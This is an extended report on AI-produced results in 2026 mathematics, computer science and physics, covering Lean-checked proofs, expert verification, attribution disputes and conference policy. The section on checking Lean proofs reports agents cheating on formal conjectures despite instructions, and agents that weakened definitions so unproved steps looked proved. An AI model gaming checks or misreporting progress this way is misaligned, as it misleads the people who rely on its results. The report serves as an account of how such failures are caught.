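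OpenAI set such a limit on 6 October, when its model proved a version of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis which says that no zero has a real part above ⅞. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The estimate of the number of primes below 10⁸⁰ could now be wrong by at most about 10⁷⁰, compared with about 10⁴⁰ under the full hypothesis. Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

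*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, of the 372 open problems covered in one release, OpenAI considered 63% fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. In one of the results, OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. One such equation is y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that the same is true for whole-number solutions. The new proof relies on two other results from the release.

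On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Few people had expected it so soon. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year.

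### Computation, optimisation and quantum theory

Computer scientists often judge how hard a problem is by comparing it with a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on", and the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods replace the 2 with a smaller number, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that this number can't get arbitrarily close to 1.

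OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false, Moon (2026) reported on 27 October in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. This doesn't by itself give anyone a practical program, since the running time could still grow exponentially and the constants could be enormous. But researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments no longer support that conclusion. One of them was only months old. It appeared in a paper inspired by the unit-distance proof and listed in OpenAI's August announcement, which showed that finding the furthest pair among many points is slow if a stronger version of the hypothesis holds. The stronger version can't be true if the weaker one is false.

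OpenAI also settled the local smoothing conjecture that month. The conjecture is about waves, which can focus into a sharp peak at one instant but look much smoother when averaged over an interval of time.

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) reports on the proof, which a committee of outside experts accepted in November. The proof solves half of another Millennium problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

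The year's main results in optimisation came on 24 November. Linear programming means finding the best outcome under limits that can all be written as simple sums, such as the most profitable mix of products from a fixed supply of materials. Existing methods were efficient, but the number of arithmetic steps they needed could depend on how many digits the figures had. OpenAI's models found an efficient method whose number of steps doesn't depend on the number of digits.

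They also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The limits in a linear program define a many-sided shape, and the popular simplex method searches for the best corner by walking along the edges. The conjecture was that a reasonably short walk exists between any two corners. Its disproof means that no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex method efficient in every case. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimisation, called these the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

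According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture is, roughly, that a quantum computer can be dramatically faster than an ordinary one only on problems with some special structure.

### What made the jump possible

The companies have revealed little about how they trained these models, most of which were unreleased when they produced the results. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October problems. Descriptions from OpenAI and others point to longer reasoning, many agents working at once, and formal checking.

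Persistence seems to have mattered in the model's work on the unit-distance problem in May. Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It went quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Tsimerman thinks models can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". A model can abandon a failed construction and start again without losing the month that a person might have spent on it.

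Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" is a yes-or-no choice, so it counts as one bit, although a surprising hint should count for more. If the hints add up to k bits, an expert without them could try all 2^k combinations. So 10,000 agents exploring different paths can replace about 13 bits of hints (2¹³ = 8,192), but not 40 bits, which would take about a trillion attempts. Parallel agents therefore help most when a proof is only a few unlikely choices away from what experts already know.

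Lean lets an agent test and correct its own steps without waiting for a mathematician. Over the summer, models became much better at translating proofs into Lean. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The Riemann proof would hardly have been usable without Lean. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

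The models themselves must also have improved a great deal, because large teams and Lean can't explain everything. Only 42% of the October problems came with a complete Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, worth $100 to $1,000. The model fully solved around 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried and made progress on a few per cent more. In January, Tao had put the success rate on Erdős problems at 1 or 2%. The two lists are different, but the October one contained many far more important problems.

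If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000. That is still cheap compared with paying a mathematician for the years already spent on some of these problems.

### New ideas or new combinations?

OpenAI said in January that its models could combine known methods but not invent anything like calculus. Much of what mathematicians have said about the later proofs fits that description. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said of the unit-distance proof that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Alon and colleagues trace the proof's main ingredients to earlier papers, some of which the AI's version did not properly cite.

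Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by luck after many attempts. He didn't say this was what had happened. He would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals.

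Shankar saw more originality in the proof, calling it extremely ingenious. He thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Daniel Litt, who had found earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems uninteresting, said this was the first result an AI had produced on its own that excited him for its own sake.

The relief about counterexamples did not last. Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and the most important result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. However, Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", though mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. Frank Calegari, another number theorist, wrote that no one had imagined proving so strong a result without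 also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

It is too early to say what ideas the Riemann proof contains. In March, Tao said that a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). This makes a new connection more likely than a new type of mathematics, but Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

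OpenAI's January statement may therefore still be right, since none of these results is clearly comparable to calculus. But it ruled out much less than it seemed to. Mathematicians had thought certain problems needed new methods because the known ones had failed, yet known methods were enough to solve several of them.

### From expert guidance to a single prompt

In the best results of late 2025 and January 2026, a person usually guided the model or passed its work to another system. Ernest Ryu steered ChatGPT for three evenings to prove one theorem in optimisation. By October, OpenAI said a single agent had produced almost every result in its release from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). People still chose the problems, but they didn't have to understand them well enough to suggest an approach.

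Litt had pointed out in May that mathematicians work differently. A person picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, while the most successful autonomous systems had gone through whole lists and solved some of the problems. Working through lists suits fields with many separate, clearly stated questions. In his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, many people develop theories over decades, and AI had made little difference so far.

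The hardest problems took more than one prompt. The Navier–Stokes proof needed thousands of agents, and the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. Alpöge worked with Claude for months on the full Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where he thought two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

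## Who checks AI's results, and who gets the credit?

In October 2025, Thomas Bloom publicly pointed out that Weil had overstated what GPT-5 had done with the Erdős problems. A year later, OpenAI was publishing Lean proofs with many of its results and asking outside experts to examine the most important ones. Lean has made it much easier to check whether a proof is valid. People still have to check whether the proven theorem matches the one announced and work out whose ideas the proof uses, and these questions caused most of the arguments in 2026.

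OpenAI gradually changed how its results were checked. In February it tested a model on ten problems set by specialists. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), OpenAI initially thought one answer was probably correct, then reassessed it after experts and other readers criticised it. In May a group of mathematicians, including Bloom, reviewed the unit-distance proof and published a companion paper with a simpler version. In August OpenAI released ten results with a Lean proof for each.

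### What a Lean proof guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that formal checking goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean passes each step to a small core program called the kernel, which accepts it only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. It therefore makes no difference whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof. The kernel can have bugs, however. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that helps mathematicians learn Lean, mentions one that affected its soundness, the kind of bug that could let a false proof through.

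Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines a prime as any whole number above 1. Lean will accept a very short proof, because every even number n above 2 equals 2 + (n − 2), and both terms count as primes under that definition. The proof is valid, but it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

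AI-written proofs need particular care because training can reward a model for anything the checker accepts. Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% of the agents cheated after being told not to, according to The Next Web. Lean can list every axiom and unproved step that a theorem depends on, which exposes the crudest tricks, but someone has to read the definitions to find the others. Xena recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code. In mid-November, nobody had applied them systematically to OpenAI's October release.

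Agents can also go wrong in ways that are harder to spot. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes agents translating a long proof from quantum computing into Lean. One early entry was supposed to construct a mathematical object but instead assumed that it existed with the required properties. Elsewhere, an equation was true only because of how the agents had defined one of its terms. When the team restored the proper statements, the number of steps marked as unproved rose from one to as many as ten, so the project had been further from finished than it looked. In other places the original paper was wrong, and human supervisors had to decide whether to correct the paper or the Lean version.

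### Checking the papers themselves

Mathematicians usually read the paper and not the Lean code, and the paper can contain mistakes that the code doesn't. Many AI papers have no Lean code at all. By Xena's count, OpenAI's October release had 722 papers, and about 45% of them came with some code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without code because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it includes only errors found within a few weeks.

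The Sienickis looked at 18 assessments of individual chapters in OpenAI's August paper, which devotes a chapter to each of the ten results. None of the assessments records a confirmed error in a main theorem. This is encouraging, but the Sienickis helped to write some of the assessments, and some reviewers checked the proofs in more depth than others.

The Sienickis had earlier reported an error in one lemma of OpenAI's proof about games in which two players share entangled particles but can't communicate. The proof shows that if the players can't be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning many simultaneous copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. The lemma has a condition about the players' chance of losing another copy. The Sienickis read it as the chance of winning, which would have made the lemma wrong. In the paper, a bar over the symbol for a win turns it into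 a loss, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The printed lemma was right, and the Sienickis withdrew their criticism.

One proof, about the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, remains only partly checked. One of its two reviewers found no error but called for major revision because several steps were too compressed to verify. The Lean proof supports the theorem if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, but it doesn't help readers follow the paper's argument.

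Later research can also serve as a check. A paper by Song proves a stronger version of OpenAI's result on lattice problems, so if Song is right and the two papers use the same definitions, OpenAI's weaker result must also be true. Zhou, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a separate counterexample to another conjecture that OpenAI had disproved, so that work is independent of OpenAI's proof but not of its models.

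### Understanding a proof

Henry Yuen spent a couple of years as a graduate student on the problem about entangled players, and proved a weaker result in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that OpenAI's proof was correct but said of the Lean version, "that doesn't give me any understanding." OpenAI's paper explained the routine set-up at length but introduced the crucial step deep in the text, as if it were obvious. Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else it could prove. He spent an hour asking ChatGPT such questions and came away mostly frustrated.

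Specialists can work this out eventually. OpenAI's October release included a model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied the proof closely with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. They used a different model, GPT-6 Astra, to help them understand it. By early November Moshkovitz was giving whiteboard lectures on the proof, according to Aaronson.

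### The outside experts

For three of its October discoveries, OpenAI recruited groups of outside experts to act as "shepherds". According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), it asked them to understand and verify the proofs, write explanations that people could follow, trace the earlier work behind them and decide how to release the material. This gave the experts a good deal of control over the results, although OpenAI chose which ones to send out.

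The Nobel-winning physicist David Gross chaired the five-member committee that examined the proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the Yang–Mills Millennium problem. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

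The committee found two problems that Lean could not have caught. The theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, as Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November.

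The committee kept OpenAI's material private while checking it, which was controversial. A short delay lets experts publish a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But until then, nobody else can check the proof or build on it. The committee still favours a short, fixed delay, but it thinks physicists should settle the policy in an open discussion, preferably organised by a professional society. In the meantime, it has released everything it had, marked as unassessed.

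A theorem can also solve the official problem without being the result specialists most wanted. The official Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a very contrived one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians proved within ten days that the blow-up disappears without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that OpenAI had settled the prize problem but that "the most important problem is unsolved".

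### The misconduct complaints of August

Mathematicians had noticed problems with credit in May. Melanie Matchett Wood, a reviewer of the unit-distance proof, told Scientific American that the literature contained very similar ideas that the AI had not credited. If a person had known those results and left them out, she said, it would have been "professional malpractice".

The complaints became more serious in August. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that OpenAI's result on packing balls in high dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called the company's behaviour deliberate and systematic, and said it pointed to research misconduct.

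Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge had a milder complaint about the credit given for the proof that produced the first non-sofic group. The proof's key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, yet OpenAI had said in its announcement that there had been no progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI reworded the announcement, said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and promised small updates to the paper.

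Anyone can compare OpenAI's argument with Miller's 2016 paper, but it is much harder to show that OpenAI deliberately omitted the paper. GPT-5 had already given Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan a published proof without naming its source. But OpenAI knew about this risk, because the episode appears in its own collection of case studies, and it had models that were very good at finding old papers. Even if nobody meant to take credit for Miller's idea, OpenAI could have searched harder before announcing the result.

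### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced their result on the Euler equations on 7 September, the day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then used the same method. He and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster wanted to know whether the drafts had reached OpenAI's model, but wrote that he didn't know and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

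OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set its new model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents first solved a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group of agents and pass them on. The agents finished on 5 September, and OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians the next day.

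The conversations went badly. Sébastien Bubeck, who spoke for OpenAI, published his own account, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares with Buckmaster's:

| Point in dispute | Buckmaster | Bubeck and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human guidance | Bubeck's claim of "very little human input" was untrue | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute to the mathematics |
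| Authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from his own work, but thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of OpenAI's |
| Bubeck's remark about Buckmaster's career | A threat | "Extremely poor choice of words", for which he apologised |
| Use of the pair's drafts | He doesn't know | Nobody at OpenAI saw them, and neither did its agents |

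The accounts of human guidance are partly compatible. People at OpenAI may have contributed no mathematics but still done a lot by choosing the problems, moving agents between them and deciding which ideas to share.

OpenAI says rumours of the pair's work prompted its whole effort. A rumour that someone has solved a problem suggests that the problem is worth spending millions of dollars on, but gives much less information about how to solve it. OpenAI says it gave its agents all four official versions of the problem, so knowing the right version would have given them at most two bits of information on Timothy Gowers's scale of hints. The similar method is also weak evidence of copying, because both proofs build on work that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already made public, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

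The question about training is harder to settle, because a company can remove the names from users' conversations and still train a new model on the mathematical ideas in them. On 8 September OpenAI wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The next evening it told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

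The second statement is firmer but omits Alpöge's prompts and anything older than two months, although the drafts closest to the final result were presumably recent. Outsiders can't verify either statement. The Next Web suggests it would help to know which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and what the agents' logs contain.

OpenAI has recognised that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and has said it does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize. When The Next Web compared the two accounts in September, no independent body had examined them. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published an open letter. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that they criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding.

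### New rules for a conference

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. AI had already affected other conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that submissions to SODA, another theory conference, had risen by 50% in a year, and submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had tripled to 60,000.

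STOC limited each author to five submissions. It had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list has 1,665. The limit stops one person from submitting dozens of papers, but it doesn't cap the number of people who submit. If every paper needs three reviews, each of the programme committee's 99 members would have about 50 to do, compared with about 24 for 800 papers, though members can pass some papers to outside reviewers.

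STOC also required a video of 20 to 30 minutes with each paper, in which at least one author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they can reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. Watching all the videos would take at least 555 hours. A video is a weaker test than a conversation, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote and nobody can ask a follow-up question. The requirement does at least make authors do some work for every submission.

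STOC's call for papers also requires human authors to put their names to the work, post it publicly and disclose any substantial use of AI. Reviewers may use language models too, but remain responsible for their reviews. The organisers describe the rules as experiments. They will announce which papers they have accepted on 1 February 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Checking a partner's suggestions

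Weil describes AI as a sparring partner that offers ideas for a scientist to check. A mathematician can now use the proof assistant Lean to check the logic and spend her time on the statement, the sources and the reasons the proof works.

This arrangement depends on whoever benefits from a suggestion also checking it. But in the October release, OpenAI produced 722 papers and got the publicity, while much of the work of understanding them fell to other people. The Yang–Mills committee took about a month to report on its first submission. At that rate, one committee would need about 60 years to get through all 722 papers. Most of them are surely easier to assess, but few fields have many people of that calibre with a month to spare.

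The Navier–Stokes dispute raises a different problem for Weil's idea. An AI model is most useful as a sparring partner when a scientist shares her unfinished work, but the company that makes the model may now be competing with her. Buckmaster and Alpöge used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him on 6 September, the day after its agents had finished their own proof, that its model did not look up user data. A scientist in their position could choose a plan that excludes her conversations from training, or run an open model on her own computers. The open model would keep her drafts private but would probably be less capable.

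## What did AI change in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine?

Theoretical physics came closest to repeating what happened in mathematics. In February 2026 GPT-5.2 helped a team of physicists with a single formula, and by October a newer model could do almost any well-defined calculation that physicists knew how to do themselves. In chemistry and biology, general models took over some of the design and analysis done before and after an experiment. The experiments themselves took about as long as before, and testing a medicine on patients still took years.

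### The gluon formula

The February result concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To work out how likely gluons are to interact in a particular way, physicists calculate a quantity called an amplitude by adding up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the interaction could happen. The first approximation uses only tree diagrams, which contain no closed loops. Even then, the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, although many terms often cancel and leave a short formula.

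A gluon has positive helicity if its spin points along its direction of travel, and negative helicity if it points the other way. In 1986 Parke and Taylor found a short formula for tree amplitudes with exactly two negative-helicity gluons. Physicists had a textbook argument that tree amplitudes with only one were zero.

The argument relies on counting. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, which describes its spin, and a diagram contributes only if each of these vectors pairs with either another polarisation vector or a momentum. Physicists can choose the polarisation vectors so that pairing any two of them gives zero, so each must pair with a momentum. But a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta. With five gluons, at most three momenta are available for five vectors, so every diagram gives zero.

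This choice of vectors involves dividing by numbers that compare the negative gluon with each of the others. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the choice is impossible when these numbers are zero, an alignment they call half-collinear. The amplitude can then be nonzero. Real momenta can't align this way in ordinary spacetime, so they worked in Klein space, a mathematical setting with two dimensions of time and two of space. No collider could observe these amplitudes directly, but they may help explain why a simplified version of the theory has many complicated solutions even though its tree diagrams had seemed to give almost nothing.

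The physicists found the loophole and calculated the amplitudes for three to six gluons by hand. Apart from a standard prefactor, the answers are built from factors s, each of which is +1 or −1 depending on the gluons' momenta. For four gluons the amplitude is ½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄), which can only be 1, 0 or −1. But the formulas for three, four, five and six gluons have 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms, and the team could not find a simple rule behind them.

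GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the formulas for a special case, in which the negative gluon decays into all the others. It then guessed a formula for any number of gluons, n. The formula multiplies n − 2 factors, each equal to 0 or 1, and attaches a sign, so six gluons need four factors instead of 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal model then spent about 12 hours on the problem, reached the same formula and proved it. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicists took a week to check the solution by hand. Weil signed the paper on OpenAI's behalf.

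Alex Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. That is generous, because people discovered that the amplitudes aren't zero, and the AI found and proved a simple formula for some of them. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) divides the credit this way and traces the key insight to earlier work by Edward Witten and others. Anthropic is a rival of OpenAI, but the amplitudes paper supports Anthropic's account.

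Andrew Strominger of Harvard, another of the physicists, had tried an earlier version of ChatGPT on the problem in spring 2025 but said it "just fumbled". He wasn't sure how much time GPT-5.2 had saved. "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," he told the Harvard Gazette, or maybe they would never have found one. He expected the result to interest specialists in one part of the field.

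The most detailed outside assessment comes from Krys, a physicist who spent four years on amplitudes like these. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, he judged that simplifying the formulas took PhD-level skills, and gave himself less than a 5% chance of producing the proof without a lot of help. When he tested whether a model could have found the loophole, Claude Opus 4.6 spotted the flaw in the textbook argument only after he gave it a hint. OpenAI did not release the conversations behind the paper, so he couldn't tell how much guidance its models had needed.

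Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to research amplitudes, was less impressed. His blog posts from that summer and autumn, including *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You* on 4gravitons, describe AI's results in the field before September as "student-level". He and Krys were judging different things, since a proof can be too hard for most specialists to find and still not bring the field closer to solving its big problems.

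Later papers suggest that the formula is right and that specialists found it useful. In March, Lupsasca's team extended it to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). Krys thought this would normally take experts weeks or months, but reports that the team essentially gave the model the first paper and asked it to generalise. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) recovers the four-gluon amplitude by a different route, starting from a curved spacetime. *Gluons and Knots* (2026) gives a new way to write the amplitudes that reduces them to a single term in several cases. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that the textbook argument still holds for gluons that aren't specially aligned.

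### Longer calculations with less supervision

At the start of the year, a model still needed close supervision to produce a physics paper. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard directed Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum field theory and concluded in *Vibe physics* that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet". The paper's central formula was wrong until he stepped in, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Opus 4.5 used in supervised theoretical physics research workflow*. Claude had also invented terms and left some checks unfinished.

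By September, Claude could do a much longer calculation almost alone. In August, von Hippel had challenged AI companies to solve an outstanding problem in his old field using only as much computing power as an academic could afford. He suggested, among others, calculating an amplitude for six particles in a theory that physicists use to try out new methods, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Each additional closed loop in the diagrams makes the answer more precise and the calculation far larger. Lance Dixon of Stanford and his colleagues had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, and von Hippel wanted nine.

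Two physicists at Anthropic gave the problem to Claude Fable 5.1 in a single prompt, and after that asked only for progress reports every few hours. Claude finished within days, using Dixon's method, which starts with a large set of candidate functions and eliminates those that break a law of physics. 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* that Claude did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Dixon then verified the result. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000.

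In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the computing power it needed, since nobody can tell in advance how hard an idea is to find. But the problem needed less computing power than he expected. On 4gravitons, he reports that running Claude accounted for at least 90% of the computing cost, so the calculation itself cost no more than about $200 per route. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Claude's achievement was to follow a difficult published method for days without losing track. Anthropic paid von Hippel for his article, and he hasn't seen Claude's logs, but anyone can test the claim on similar problems because the model is public.

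A test published in October measured this ability more systematically. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 problems that other physicists had solved but never published, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each would take a leading specialist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60% in September, and that GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90%. Raju's team showed Astra the official answers to the problems it had apparently got wrong, and Astra's output attributed each discrepancy to an error in the official answer. This was correct in every case but one, which raised Astra's score to 49 out of 50 and means that roughly five of the specialists' answers must have been wrong. Astra needed one prompt per problem, and each correct answer cost less than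 $3 on average.

Physicists have begun to use models in the same way. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him his subscription for free. 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that preprints in theoretical high-energy physics rose by about 30% from the year before, after two decades in which annual growth had not exceeded 8%.

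Raju doesn't plan a second version of the test, because physicists had already given him the hardest problems they could solve. They don't agree on what would count as an answer to some of the unsolved questions. Several theories of quantum gravity are consistent as far as anyone knows, and nobody can build instruments nearly good enough to test which is right. Von Hippel wrote that the choice depends on "which bullets you're willing to bite", and he doesn't think technical skill can settle it. OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined mostly confirmed what physicists already assumed. In late November, 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) put physics 6 to 12 months behind mathematics and said AI had made no discovery in physics that physicists recognise as major.

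Models have also been weaker at choosing questions. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes letting Claude look for problems that suited it instead of assigning it his own. He used the results to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first these applications were often correct but of little scientific interest, and experts in each field had to steer Claude towards questions they cared about. This fits the view that asking good questions is still entirely up to people, which Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind defended when he disagreed with Schwartz at a meeting covered by Physics World.

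### Designing proteins

Biologists had good AI tools before Weil's forecast, but most, like AlphaFold, were specialised. Retro Biosciences, which OpenAI profiled in its January report, also used a specialised model. Retro wants to rejuvenate old cells, and it started with four natural proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell but usually convert fewer than one cell in a thousand.

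The obvious remedy is to alter the proteins, but there are too many possible variants to test. One of the proteins, SOX2, is a chain of 317 amino acids, and changing just three gives about 36 billion variants. OpenAI trained a small model called GPT-4b micro on protein sequences and structures and on biological texts, then used it to propose new versions of SOX2 and KLF4, another of the four proteins. Retro's scientists made a few hundred of these, put them into human cells and measured markers that appear as a cell turns into a stem cell. More than 30% of the SOX2 variants and nearly half of the KLF4 variants outperformed the natural protein. The best combinations raised the markers more than fiftyfold.

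These figures are the companies' own, and a marker shows only that a cell has started to change, not that it would be safe or useful in a patient. The work also dates from 2025, and GPT-4b micro isn't the kind of model Weil's prediction was about. OpenAI came closer to that kind in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a language model. But OpenAI presumably wouldn't have built a separate model for biologists if it thought its general one was enough for them.

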